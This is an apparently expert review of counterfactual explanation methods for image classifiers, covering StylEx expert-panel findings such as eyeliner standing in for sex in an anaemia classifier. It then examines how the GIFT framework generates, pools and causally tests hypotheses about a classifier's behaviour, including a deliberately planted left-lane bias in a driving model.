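The third stage counts the images in which a coordinate makes a difference, whereas AttFind averages the coordinate's effect. This prevents one huge response from raising an attribute's rank. Of 5,952 coordinates, the researchers dropped 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. For the rest, they usually set the cut-off at around 10 per cent of images, but tuned it by hand for each classifier. Across the eight tasks, 42 attributes remained.

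The eye panel had eight members and the X-ray panel seven, with six people on both. They included medical specialists, machine learning engineers, epidemiologists and an expert on how people use technology. For each attribute, they watched five animated images and saw how the classifier's prediction changed. The doctors noted what they saw, and the social scientists read those notes before adding their comments. Everyone then reviewed all the notes alone before the group met. They did not have to reach a consensus, though they usually did.

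### Eyeliner and anaemia

One of the classifiers predicts from photographs of the outer eye whether a patient's haemoglobin is low, a sign of anaemia. The photographs come from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles. StylEx found a coordinate that darkens the edge of the upper eyelid, and the darker the edge, the more likely the classifier is to predict low haemoglobin.

The machine learning researchers described the change as "eye makeup". The medical expert pointed out that women wear more makeup than men and also tend to have lower haemoglobin. The wider panel noticed that the edit made black eyeliner in particular thicker and denser, and wondered whether the effect would hold for darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

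Lang and colleagues had trained the same network to predict sex and whether the patient was over 60. Adding eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel therefore hypothesized that eyeliner acts as a stand-in for sex, a link that developers would need to remove before anyone used the classifier on patients.

The edits show that the classifier responds to eyeliner, provided the coordinate changes nothing else. Sex is a plausible but less certain explanation for this response, because the two predictions come from one network and could each respond to eyeliner for separate reasons. The panel suggested repeating the analysis separately for each sex. If women with eyeliner were no more anaemic than women without it, the explanation would look much stronger.

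Some attributes are harder to dismiss than the link between eyeliner and anaemia. In the same kind of photograph, a paler eyelid margin made the classifier more likely to predict high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the pallor could be a sign of disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. Lang and colleagues present this as a lead for research, but also list irritants, medication and makeup as possible causes. The edits provide the same kind of evidence for both attributes, and the panel treated pallor as a possible biological sign and eyeliner as an artefact because of what it already knew about medicine and makeup. Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes, and a study of patients would be needed to test whether the eyelid finding is real.

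### When an explanation fits too easily

Sometimes the edits contradicted what the experts expected. Many older people have a corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea. Before seeing the direction of the effect, the doctors expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar, because both become more common with age. It went with lower predicted blood sugar. Researchers who knew the dataset then suggested that the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age in the same data could have refuted this explanation, but they supported it.

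In a less reassuring X-ray case, Lang and colleagues' results and tables link darker, overexposed images to the prediction "abnormal", while their abstract and discussion link underexposure to it. The panel explained that hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, and that these machines produce images of more variable quality. This explanation would fit either direction, so the classifier's actual behaviour can't count for or against it. The panel also proposed a better test, looking for the effect separately in images taken sitting and standing.

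### What experts add and what they bring with them

Without specialists, many of these attributes would have no usable name. A dermatologist recognizes an atypical pigment network and knows what it usually means, where a layperson might see only a blotchier lesion. Specialists also know how hospitals collect images, which led the panel to suspect portable X-ray machines and missing patients. An automatic ranking would have listed eyeliner and eyelid pallor side by side without indicating that they might need to be handled differently.

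But the names experts give to features can change, and so can their judgements of whether a feature is medically plausible. The preprint by DeGrave and colleagues reported that more textured skin, "e.g., skin grooves", went with benign predictions for Scanoma and ModelDerm. DeGrave's thesis describes the corresponding finding as "reticulation", a net-like pattern. The preprint also found no dermatological literature to support the use of any of these background features. For the same classifiers, the thesis treats brown spots as a possible clue rather than a possible artefact, because they may be sun damage. It cites a study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did.

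Experts' expectations also affect what gets into the pool. Blinding kept the dermatologists from favouring a particular classifier, but not from looking for the features they had learned to look for, and DeGrave notes that readers with other training might have recorded different ones. The filter was more explicit in the study by Lang and colleagues, where the panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes and one expert in each field chose them, partly for how clear and physiologically plausible they looked. Most of the 15 would therefore be expected to have a sensible explanation, and the fact that they did tells us little about the other 27. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that experts could not describe or explain some of the changes they saw.

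Independent readers make disagreement visible, as when the dermatologists' counts diverged. Panel members who have read the doctors' notes first are likely to see what the doctors saw, and there may be no record of what each member would have said alone. But a panel is better at finding explanations because its members can correct one another.

Both designs take a lot of expert time. The dermatologists needed about half an hour for twenty pairs, so each would need roughly 24 hours to read 960 pairs, not counting the screening. Adding a sixth classifier would take each of them almost five more hours and could shrink the pool, since every image would also have to pass the screening for the new classifier.

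## GIFT: turning image pairs into written hypotheses

In the skin-lesion study, dermatologists described the image pairs and the researchers merged the descriptions. GIFT automates both jobs. One model describes in words how each counterfactual differs from its original, and a large language model reads all the descriptions and proposes what the target classifier might be responding to. Zablocki and colleagues posted GIFT in November 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The results below come from the revision. Their journal version followed in 2026, and its title describes GIFT only as a framework "towards" global explanations.

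GIFT arrives at its hypotheses in three stages:

1. For each image x in a sample, make a counterfactual x′ that the target classifier M labels differently.
2. Let a captioning model CC describe how x′ differs from x. The result is a change caption.
3. Give a language model every change caption, together with the labels before and after the edit, and ask which factors could explain the flips.

The language model turns the set of triples (CC(x, x′), M(x), M(x′)) into a set of hypotheses. Only the first stage has access to the classifier. The captioner receives two images without labels, and the language model receives captions and labels without images, so it cannot check a caption against the images. GIFT then tests the hypotheses by editing more images.

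### Making the pairs

Zablocki and colleagues tried GIFT on three image datasets. CLEVR contains computer-rendered scenes of simple objects in different shapes, colours and materials. CelebA contains faces, and BDD-OIA contains street scenes filmed from the front of a car.

For CLEVR and the street scenes, GIFT uses OCTET, a method that Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed for driving. Most driving decisions depend on the positions of other road users, the road markings and the traffic lights, so the method needs to edit objects one at a time. Its generator, BlobGAN, composes a picture from blobs that represent the objects in the scene. *TACE* (2024), which adapts OCTET to medical images, describes two kinds of code behind the blobs, one for spatial layout and one for style. OCTET finds blobs that reproduce a photograph and then adjusts them until the label flips. These edits change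 many pixels but few things in the scene. For example, a car can appear, vanish or move into a free lane.

On CLEVR, Zablocki and colleagues skipped the reconstruction step. They trained a BlobGAN with 15 blobs for scenes of up to ten objects and used it to generate both the original and the edited image in each pair. Nothing is lost in reconstruction, but this is an easier task than editing a real photograph.

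For faces they used ACE. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, built it around an ordinary adversarial attack, which solves

arg min over x′ of: L_class(F(x′); y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

L_class is the flip term and d is the distance from the original. The filter F makes the result readable. It adds a little noise to x′ and then removes the noise with a diffusion model before the picture reaches the classifier. This tends to erase faint adversarial patterns, so the search has to make changes large enough to remain after filtering. The filter can also alter irrelevant details, such as the hairstyle in an edit that adds a smile. ACE therefore marks the areas where the edited picture differs most from the original and restores the original everywhere else.

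The choice of generator limits what GIFT can discover. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that ACE cannot assess whether an object's position matters, so GIFT would be unlikely to find a rule about the left lane from ACE's edits. For such scenes, GIFT could now use the method from *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* instead of OCTET. It also edits objects separately but draws them with a diffusion model.

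### Writing the change captions

A change caption describes only the difference between two images. For CLEVR, Zablocki and colleagues used CLIP4IDC, a small specialised model trained on pairs of CLEVR scenes with written descriptions of what changed. It produces captions such as "The red thing became purple." CLIP4IDC makes few mistakes, but it cannot describe changes of shape or size, so they tested GIFT only on rules about colour and material.

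No such specialist model was available for faces or streets, so Zablocki and colleagues used Pixtral-12B, a general model that accepts images and text. They instructed it to list how the second image differs from the first, one change per line, and not to guess or include anything the images share. Each line names an element, then a detail, then the change. For the worked example in the prompt, they picked a random pair and wrote out the differences themselves. The driving version of the example has eight lines, which cover three lanes, a faded pedestrian crossing, a new green light, a brighter car, a missing streetlight and a brighter dashboard.

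Pixtral's captions are longer and less reliable than those for CLEVR. Most of their content is accurate, but Zablocki and colleagues found that some captions describe changes that are not in the images.

### The prompt that pools them

The pooling prompt is the same for all three kinds of image. Zablocki and colleagues tell the language model that each description lists the changes between two images, and that these changes switched a binary classifier's decision between class 0 and class 1. They ask it to summarise, from all the descriptions, the main factors behind the choice of class. They add that the descriptions are noisy and may contradict one another, so it should concentrate on factors that appear consistently across many of them. The factors must also be testable, meaning observable and measurable in an image. The model returns a bulleted list.

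The captions follow, each under a heading such as "From class 0 to class 1". The prompt omits what the classes mean. If it included a meaning such as "cannot turn right", the model could fill the list with red lights and road signs from general knowledge, regardless of the captions. Omitting the names makes this harder, although captions about lanes and dashboards still reveal that the classifier is related to driving.

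### What one caption leaves open

Zablocki and colleagues illustrate the need for pooling with the example of a red metal ball that becomes brown. Suppose the label went from 1 to 0. Class 1 might require a red object, a red metal object, or a red ball. Or the classifier might assign class 0 to any scene with something brown in it, which would make the loss of red irrelevant. The change already rules out a few rules, such as "Class 1 contains a metal object", which cannot explain the flip because the ball is still metal.

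More image pairs can distinguish between the remaining rules. The four captions in this table are invented examples for a classifier that assigns class 1 to scenes with a red metal object. "Yes" means the rule could explain the flip.

| Flip | Change caption | Red object | Red metal object | Red ball | Nothing brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | The red metal ball became brown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
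| 1 to 0 | The red metal ball became purple | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 to 1 | A red metal cube appeared | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1 to 0 | The red metal cylinder became rubber | No | Yes | No | No |

The purple ball rules out the brown rule, because the label flips without anything turning brown. The cube rules out "red ball". The cylinder is still red after the last edit, but the label flips anyway, so a rule about all red objects cannot explain it. Only "red metal object" fits all four.

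This works because every caption is correct and mentions a single change. Suppose a fifth caption reads "the grey cube moved" for a pair in which a red metal ball had also vanished. Strict elimination would then discard the true rule along with the others. The prompt therefore asks for factors that recur, a criterion that tolerates faulty captions better but is less exact. Elimination also cannot find a rule that is not on the list, and some unlisted rules fit equally well. For example, "a red metal object or a green ball" also explains all four flips, and no caption about red objects would count against it.

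### Recovering known rules

CLEVR allows a check against known answers. Zablocki and colleagues trained two types of network on each of six rules (cyan object, purple object, metal object, rubber object, red metal object and yellow rubber object), giving twelve classifiers. All were at least 96 per cent accurate on validation images, so the rule used in training describes each classifier's behaviour well.

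GPT-4 pooled the captions and returned one to six hypotheses per classifier. The list included the true rule for eleven of the twelve classifiers. The exception was one of the two red-metal classifiers, for which the list contained "red object" and "metal object" but not the combination. A search for recurring factors can easily produce this error, because some captions mention a loss of red and others a loss of metal, so each half of the rule recurs more often than the whole. A person reading the list can test the combination by hand, as Zablocki and colleagues did successfully.

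For the other red-metal classifier, the list did include the right rule. It also included "rubber object", "cube" and "sphere", which a stricter reading of the captions would probably have excluded. Zablocki and colleagues prefer lists that are too long, because later tests can eliminate wrong hypotheses but not add missing ones.

There is no known list of correct factors for faces, so another language model, Qwen 2.5, proposed 27 for a classifier that sorts faces into "old" and "young". The proposed factors range from a receding hairline and forehead wrinkles to a detailed background and a low camera angle.

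### How many pairs it takes

Zablocki and colleagues used about 100 pairs for each CLEVR classifier, a number they did not tune. When they tried smaller pools, the language model could propose the correct rule from three pairs, and occasionally from two. For the driving classifier they used about 150 pairs and needed at least 20. They attribute the difference to noise in Pixtral's captions, which takes more examples to average out. They suspect that a smaller language model would perform worse on a large, noisy pool.

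Using fewer counterfactuals matters because each one needs its own optimisation, the most computationally demanding part of GIFT. But the February 2025 version gives no success rates for different pool sizes, so "three" is better read as a demonstration than as a recommended minimum. The variety of the counterfactuals also matters as much as their number. In the invented example, the two recoloured balls are consistent with three rules, while the purple ball and the rubber cylinder would have been enough to identify the right one.

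### Describing each image separately

A simpler design would caption each image separately, group the captions by label and ask the language model what distinguishes the groups. Zablocki and colleagues tried this on the same originals and counterfactuals. It recovered only four of the twelve CLEVR rules, those for metal and purple objects. For one yellow-rubber classifier, the only hypothesis was "metal object".

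The information might get lost because a flip may depend on one object in a scene of ten, and a caption of the whole scene may not mention that object. The captions for street scenes describe dark skies, tall buildings and yellow lines in both the original and the counterfactual, without emphasizing the one car that moved.

Still, the experiment changes several things at once. CLIP4IDC describes differences between images, so the captions of single images had to come from another model. For the street scenes this was Florence-2, which was given neither the detailed instructions nor the worked example that Pixtral received. The pooling prompt also differs. It groups the captions by class, so the language model can no longer tell which counterfactual came from which original. The drop from eleven rules to four is large enough that comparison within pairs probably accounts for much of it. Measuring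 how much would require using the same captioner in both conditions and keeping the pairs together.

### A planted bias in a driving classifier

The driving experiment tests whether GIFT can find an unexpected rule. It uses a classifier by Zemni and colleagues that decides whether a car can turn right. They deliberately biased the training data by also labelling images with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". A vehicle on the left doesn't normally block a right turn, so someone guessing the classifier's rules would be unlikely to think of this one.

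Zablocki and colleagues compare five ways of looking for the bias. The two results for people come from the user study by Zemni and colleagues.

| Who proposed the rule | What they had to go on | Found the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The classifier's task | No |
| People | Images and the classifier's labels | No |
| Language model | Separate captions of originals and counterfactuals | No |
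| People | Counterfactuals | 65% of them |
| GIFT | Change captions of counterfactuals | Yes |

GIFT proposed "dense traffic in left lane", as well as "dense traffic" in general and dense traffic close to the car. The list drawn from separate captions also included traffic density but did not mention lanes, and it linked heavier traffic to "can turn right", the opposite of the planted bias.

### How fair the comparisons are

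The language model without images had the hardest task. Zablocki and colleagues told it what the classifier was for and asked which biases it might have. The printed answer lists 15, including weather, road signs, bicycle lanes and the driver's age or gender. Unlike the GIFT prompt, theirs didn't request factors visible in an image, and a request for fifty guesses might well have turned up neighbouring lanes. Because the list lacks the bias, Zablocki and colleagues infer that several published systems that start from such lists would fail too. They also seem inconsistent about which model they used, since their results table credits GPT-4 but the printed answer comes from Qwen 2.5. Even so, a list drawn up without any evidence about the classifier can contain a strange bias only by luck, and planted biases are deliberately strange because real ones often are.

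The results for people are stronger evidence for counterfactuals. About two thirds of those who saw counterfactuals identified the bias, while those who saw images and labels did not. Zemni and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals help people find biases and anticipate a classifier's failures. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, found less benefit when they asked 240 people to work out which attributes mattered to a classifier of synthetic images. Counterfactuals did about as well overall as showing various images with the classifier's predictions, though they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The advantage may be greater in street scenes, where so much varies between photographs, but a test with one planted bias is not enough to establish that.

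It is harder to say whether GIFT does better than people who see the same kind of edits. The 65 per cent is a success rate over many participants, while GIFT's "yes" is one outcome for one classifier. A method that found the bias 65 per cent of the time would also produce a single success more often than not. Zablocki and colleagues say that 20 pairs suffice to find it reliably, which implies repeated runs, but they give no counts. GIFT's result also counts as a success because its list includes the bias among more sensible explanations, so a person still has to recognise that the left lane is the bias.

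The first line of the worked example in Pixtral's prompt describes a left lane that was clear and is now blocked by a car, which is the feature GIFT was supposed to discover. The pair was chosen at random, and a classifier with this bias will produce many such pairs, so the line may be there by chance. But it could still have led the captioner to look at lanes, especially the left one. Pixtral may copy from the example. Zablocki and colleagues print two captions as samples of what the pooling model reads, and one of them repeats the example's line about a brighter dashboard word for word, though the dashboard may really have become brighter. A copied line would also tend to appear whichever way the label flipped, and would then not point to either class. Rerunning the experiment with an example in which only the right lane changes would show how much the first line helped.

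## GIFT: testing the hypotheses by editing images again

GIFT's hypotheses rest on captions alone, so its fourth stage tests each one on the target classifier. An image editor adds the named feature to pictures that lack it and removes it from pictures that have it, and GIFT counts how often the classifier's label changes as expected. For the CLEVR scenes and the faces, Zablocki and colleagues used 200 images per classifier, 100 from each class, grouped by the classifier's label rather than the correct one.

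### A correlation filter before the edits

Editing images costs more than asking questions about them, so GIFT begins with a correlation. MiniCPM, a model that answers questions about pictures, decides for each image whether the feature c is present. GIFT then compares these answers with the classifier's labels y, using a measure that Zablocki and colleagues call directed information:

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

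H(c) is the entropy of the feature, which measures how uncertain we are about whether a random image contains it. It is 1 bit if half the images contain the feature, and close to zero if almost all or almost none do. I(c; y) is the mutual information, which measures how much learning the label reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the label tells us nothing about whether an image contains the feature, and 1 if it tells us for certain.

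Suppose a feature appears in 80 of the 100 images in class 1 and 20 of the 100 in class 0. Its entropy is 1 bit. Once we know the label, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits and DI is 28 per cent. If the counts were 60 and 40, DI would be only 3 per cent. For faces and street scenes, Zablocki and colleagues test a feature only if its DI is at least 15 per cent. In a symmetrical case like this one, that requires counts of about 73 and 27.

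Dividing by the entropy makes it easier for rare features to pass. A feature found in ten of the 200 images, all in class 1, provides only 0.05 bits of information, but its entropy is also low, at 0.29 bits. Its DI is therefore 18 per cent, which is enough to pass.

A high DI doesn't show that the classifier responds to the feature. Glasses and grey hair often occur on the same faces, so glasses could have a high DI even if the classifier used only hair. The filter can also discard features that affect the classifier. In the November 2024 version of their paper, Zablocki and colleagues also edited grey hair and found a larger effect than for neck wrinkles (4.5 against 3.0 per cent). But grey hair has a DI of only 12 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for neck wrinkles, so the revised version tests neck wrinkles but not grey hair.

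### Adding and removing the feature

To add an object to a CLEVR scene, GIFT looks for an empty patch of background and uses a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to fill it from a description such as "a cyan object". To remove objects, a second model locates them and Stable Diffusion paints background over them. GIFT edits faces and streets in much the same way with general-purpose models, and uses another version of Stable Diffusion for changes that affect the whole picture, such as the lighting.

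None of these editors uses the target classifier, so unlike the search that produced the counterfactuals, they cannot optimize for an adversarial pattern. They might still produce one by chance.

Let M(x) be the label of image x, either 0 or 1. Write x⁺ᶜ for the image after the editor has added the feature c, and x⁻ᶜ for the image after it has removed c. The individual causal effect is

ICE(x) = M(x⁺ᶜ) − M(x), if x lacks the feature
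ICE(x) = M(x) − M(x⁻ᶜ), if x has it

Both lines take the label with the feature and subtract the label without it, so the result is +1, 0 or −1. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average over the whole set of images X:

CaCE = (1/|X|) Σ ICE(x)

Yash Goyal, Uri Shalit and Been Kim proposed CaCE in 2019. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) applies CaCE to text classifiers and writes it as E[f | do(T = t′)] − E[f | do(T = t)]. The "do" means that someone sets the feature T to a value rather than observing it. CaCE therefore requires a changed input, whereas scores based on concept vectors use the classifier's internal activations.

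### Why GIFT reports two scores

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, counts the images whose label follows the feature. For class y, GIFT estimates it as

PNS_y = (1/|X|) · ( Σ over x with c of 1[M(x) = y and M(x⁻ᶜ) ≠ y] + Σ over x without c of 1[M(x) ≠ y and M(x⁺ᶜ) = y] )

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image with the feature counts if its label changes from y to the other label when the editor removes the feature. An image without the feature counts if its label changes to y when the editor adds the feature.

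CaCE and PNS are closely related. With two classes, every image falls into one of four groups:

| Label with the feature | Label without it | ICE | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | PNS for class 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | PNS for class 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | neither |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

Let n₁₀ be the number of images in the top row and n₀₁ the number in the row below it. The individual effects add up to n₁₀ − n₀₁, and dividing by the number of images gives

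CaCE = n₁₀/|X| − n₀₁/|X| = PNS₁ − PNS₀

In a hypothetical set of 200 faces, the classifier labels 40 dark-haired people "old" with glasses and "young" without them. It labels 40 grey-haired people the opposite way, and glasses make no difference to the other 120. Both PNS values are 20 per cent, so CaCE is zero. Anyone who read only the CaCE would conclude that glasses are irrelevant, though they change the label of 80 of the 200 faces.

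The November 2024 version of GIFT reported only the absolute value of CaCE, so it would have missed such a feature and could not show the direction of any other feature's effect. The revision keeps the sign of CaCE and adds the PNS for the class named in the hypothesis. Subtracting CaCE from this PNS gives the share of images in which the feature had the opposite effect.

### Counting what others can only bound

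PNS comes from causal statistics, where Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would occur with a cause and would not occur without it. In medicine nobody can observe this directly, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. Tian and Pearl therefore worked out upper and lower limits on PNS from trials and records.

*Causality in the Can* (2024), an analysis of diet cola and fatness, sets out their bounds in full. Write c for the feature being present, c′ for its absence, y for the label of interest and y′ for the other label. P(y_c) is the share of cases with label y if everyone is given the feature, and P(y_c′) is the share if nobody has it. Then

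PNS ≥ max{ 0, P(y_c) − P(y_c′), P(y) − P(y_c′), P(y_c) − P(y) }

PNS ≤ min{ P(y_c), P(y′_c′), P(c, y) + P(c′, y′), P(y_c) − P(y_c′) + P(c, y′) + P(c′, y) }

Terms with a subscript come from experiments and the rest from observation. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (2022) notes that the bounds take a different form if only experimental data are available. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the range that observation alone supports, from 0 to P(c, y) + P(c′, y′). The upper limit is the share of cases in which feature and label already match, since the label can't be following the feature in any other case. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) points out that the Tian–Pearl bounds assume only that the underlying causal structure is consistent with the data.

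In the example with glasses, suppose that 60 of the 120 unaffected faces are always "old" and 60 always "young". The classifier then calls 100 faces "old" if everyone wears glasses and 100 if nobody does. An ordinary trial would reveal only these two averages, which are consistent with a PNS for "old" anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent. GIFT can run the classifier on both versions of every face, so it counts the 40 faces that are "old" only with glasses and reports 20 per cent.

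Zablocki and colleagues suggest using P(y_c) − P(y_c′), one of the lower bounds, as further causal evidence. But for class 1 this difference equals CaCE if both are computed from the same pairs of images, so it adds no information to the two scores they already report.

GIFT can give a single number instead of a range because it uses the classifier's response to an artificial image as the missing outcome. If that image is a poor substitute for the real alternative, the number may be wrong, and may even fall outside the range that correct data would allow.

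### What the editor has to get right

The edit must make the intended change. If the editor is meant to remove glasses but leaves them on, the label will probably stay the same, and GIFT will count the face as one in which glasses don't matter. Similarly, if MiniCPM fails to detect glasses, GIFT will have the editor add them to a face that already has them. Both errors tend to move the scores towards zero. If edits work in half the images and the failures change nothing, a feature with a true PNS of 80 per cent will score about 40 per cent. Running MiniCPM on the edited images too would give a rough success rate for the edits.

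The edit must also leave the rest of the image unchanged. Zablocki and colleagues assume that other features stay "relatively undisturbed", and acknowledge that editing a picture is not the same as changing the scene before someone photographs it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) finds that methods for making counterfactuals often introduce colour shifts, distorted shapes and unwanted features. An editor that removes a car from the left lane has to fill in the road underneath, and it may brighten the surface or sharpen the lane markings. Such side effects can raise or lower a score. One way to measure them would be to repaint an equally large area without adding or removing the feature, and count how often the label still flips.

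The edited image must also look realistic. An edit can put glasses in the right place and leave the rest of the face unchanged, but still fail this condition because the glasses look pasted on. The target classifier was trained on photographs or computer-rendered scenes, so it may respond differently to an object that looks pasted in than to a real one. Zablocki and colleagues warn that text-guided editing can produce unrealistic images, especially for complex scenes and for detailed requests about where one vehicle should be relative to another.

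### Results on scenes with a known rule

This table gives the CaCE of the true rule for each of the twelve CLEVR classifiers, with one ResNet and one vision transformer per rule.

| True rule | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Purple object | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| Cyan object | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Red metal object | 61.6% (joined by hand) | 70.7% |
| Rubber object | 29.8% | 30.8% |
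| Metal object | 24.2% | 37.4% |

The true rule ranked first for 11 of the 12 classifiers on both CaCE and PNS. For two of those 11, the language model had proposed only one hypothesis, so there was nothing to rank. For most of the other nine, the true rule won by a clear margin. For one of the purple-object classifiers, it scored 70.2 per cent and the runner-up, "purple cylinder", scored 53.0. But for the transformer trained on metal objects, "metal object" scored 37.4 per cent and "red metal object" scored 36.4, a difference of about two images.

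The one failure was the ResNet trained on red metal objects, because its list of hypotheses lacked the combined rule. The CaCE was 42.9 per cent for "red object" and 11.6 per cent for "metal object". When Zablocki and colleagues combined the two by hand, "red object or metal object" scored 17 per cent, according to the November 2024 version, while "red metal object" scored 61.6 per cent. The scores can therefore be used to identify the right rule once someone has proposed it. They also tried having a language model refine the hypotheses using the scores, but found the early results unsatisfactory.

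Rules that are nearly right can also score well. For the ResNet trained on cyan objects, "cyan metal object" scored 50.9 per cent, because adding a cyan metal object to a scene without cyan flips the label, just as any other cyan object would. "Red object" is too broad for a classifier of red metal objects, but it scored 42.9 per cent because removing everything red also removes the red metal objects. A high score therefore means that the edit tends to change the label, but the rule may still be too narrow or too broad.

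Zablocki and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than 0.5 percentage points between PNS and CaCE could help identify wrong rules, because they say the gap is never that large for rules that are true or too specific. In their full results, however, the gap is 1.0 for "cyan cube", which is too specific. The gap is also only 0.5 for "red object" on the transformer trained on red metal objects, although that rule is too broad. Half a percentage point corresponds to a single image, so this is a very fragile way to sort hypotheses.

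Even irrelevant features rarely score zero. On the same transformer, "sphere" had a CaCE of 9.6 per cent and "cube" 11.1 per cent. The editor may sometimes have drawn a cube that was both red and metal, or damaged something else in the scene. A score of around 10 per cent is therefore weak evidence for a rule.

### Why "metal object" scored only 24.2 per cent

The ResNet trained on metal objects rarely departs from its rule, so if every edit worked, adding or removing metal would change the label in nearly every scene and the score would be close to 100 per cent. The low score therefore suggests that some edits failed, but this is an inference from the results, since Zablocki and colleagues do not explain it.

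Poor detection is an unlikely cause, because the DI for "metal object" is 88.9 per cent, so MiniCPM's answers closely match the classifier's labels. The editing is a more likely cause, particularly the removals. CLEVR objects come in eight colours but only two materials, so a scene with a purple object often has just one, while a scene with metal objects usually has several. The classifier will keep its label until all of them are removed. If the editor successfully removes any one object 80 per cent of the time, it will remove all four metal objects from a scene only 41 per cent of the time.

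The results for the other classifier of metal objects support this explanation. There, "red metal object" scored 36.4 per cent. Removing only the red metal objects should rarely flip a classifier that accepts any metal, because other metal objects usually remain. Nearly all of the 36.4 per cent must therefore come from adding a red metal object to scenes that had no metal. Editing "metal object", the true rule, should produce those flips and many more from removing every metal object in the other scenes. It scored only about one percentage point higher, which suggests that these removals almost never worked.

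Reporting the results for additions and removals separately would settle the question. Zablocki and colleagues define a measure for each in their appendix. The probability of necessity is the share of images with the feature and label y that lose the label when the feature is removed. The probability of sufficiency is the share of images with neither the feature nor the label that gain the label when the feature is added. PNS is a weighted sum of the two, but their result tables list only PNS.

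The scores of true rules on CLEVR range from 24 to 72 per cent, although the classifiers all follow their rules almost perfectly. If failed edits explain these scores, they mainly measure how well the editor works, and a low score for an unknown classifier could mean either that the feature hardly matters or that the editor is bad at changing it. Comparing hypotheses about the same classifier is safer, but only if the editor changes the features about equally well.

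### Glasses and hairlines

Six of the 27 features proposed for the "old" face classifier passed the DI filter. The last column of this table gives the share of faces in which the feature favoured "young", calculated as PNS minus CaCE.

| Feature | DI | CaCE | PNS for "old" | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
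| Wrinkles around eyes | 20.7% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Correlation was a poor guide to the effect of an edit. A receding hairline had the highest DI, but editing it changed the label in the expected direction in only ten of 200 faces and in the opposite direction in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Glasses only just passed the filter but had by far the largest effect. Zablocki and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data, where glasses and the label "old" often occur together.

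GIFT interprets the low scores as a sign that the classifier is robust and doesn't rely too much on any single feature. That may be right, but the results on CLEVR make it hard to tell. There, "sphere" and "cube" both scored higher for the transformer trained on red metal objects than every feature here except glasses, though the datasets and editors differ. The ranking may also partly reflect how easy each edit is, since a diffusion model can easily paint glasses onto a face, but a convincing receding hairline is probably much harder.

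The scores also changed between the two versions of the paper. The CaCE for a receding hairline fell from 6.5 per cent in November 2024 to 2.0 per cent in the revision, a difference of nine faces in 200. The score for wrinkles around the eyes fell from 9.0 to 6.5 per cent, while the score for glasses rose from 10.5 to 11.5 per cent.

Zablocki and colleagues then combined features by hand, using those with a PNS of at least 5 per cent. Glasses and a receding hairline together had a PNS of 25.4 per cent, more than the sum of their separate scores, 21 per cent. The highest figure was 28.9 per cent, for glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes. A classifier that adds up several signs of age and compares the total with a threshold would produce this pattern. If a face needs 3 more points to be classified as "old", and glasses add 2 and a receding hairline adds 1.5, neither edit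 alone changes the label but the two together do.

But the single and combined scores may not be directly comparable. With 200 images, every score should be a multiple of 0.5 per cent, and all the single-feature scores are. The scores for glasses with a receding hairline, 24.6 per cent for CaCE and 25.4 for PNS, are not, and a difference of 0.8 points is possible only if there were at most 142 faces. Faces that already had just one of the two features may have been left out, since they count neither as having the combination nor as lacking it. If so, the extra 4.4 points could partly come from using different faces. Running the single edits again on the same faces would show how much of the increase comes from combining the features.

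### The planted bias

For the driving classifier, GIFT's hypothesis about the planted bias, "dense traffic in left lane", had a CaCE of 45 per cent and a PNS of 47 per cent. The label changed as the hypothesis predicted in nearly half the images and in the opposite direction in only about 2 per cent. These scores are far above those of the irrelevant features on CLEVR. Zablocki and colleagues also show edits that convincingly add vehicles to the left lane or remove them. Together with the known bias in the training data, these results are good evidence that the classifier responds to left-lane traffic.

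But the bias had a DI of only 10.3 per cent in the November 2024 version, which lists the DI of all 13 hypotheses. The revised version gives 15 per cent as the cut-off for testing. If the DI values have not changed, applying that cut-off strictly would have discarded the bias before it was tested by editing images.

The planted bias also came second, behind "dense traffic", which had a CaCE of 51 per cent and a PNS of 53. "Dense traffic close to ego-vehicle", meaning close to the car with the camera, had 27 and 29. Zablocki and colleagues consider both of these reasonable grounds for not turning right. The scores cannot confirm this, because an editor that fills the road with traffic will usually put vehicles in the left lane too. Much of the 51 per cent could therefore come from the planted bias.

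To separate the two, the editor would have to add traffic everywhere except the left lane. The list of hypotheses included a suitable candidate, "dense traffic in middle lane", but its DI was only 0.3 per cent, so Zablocki and colleagues did not test it with edits.

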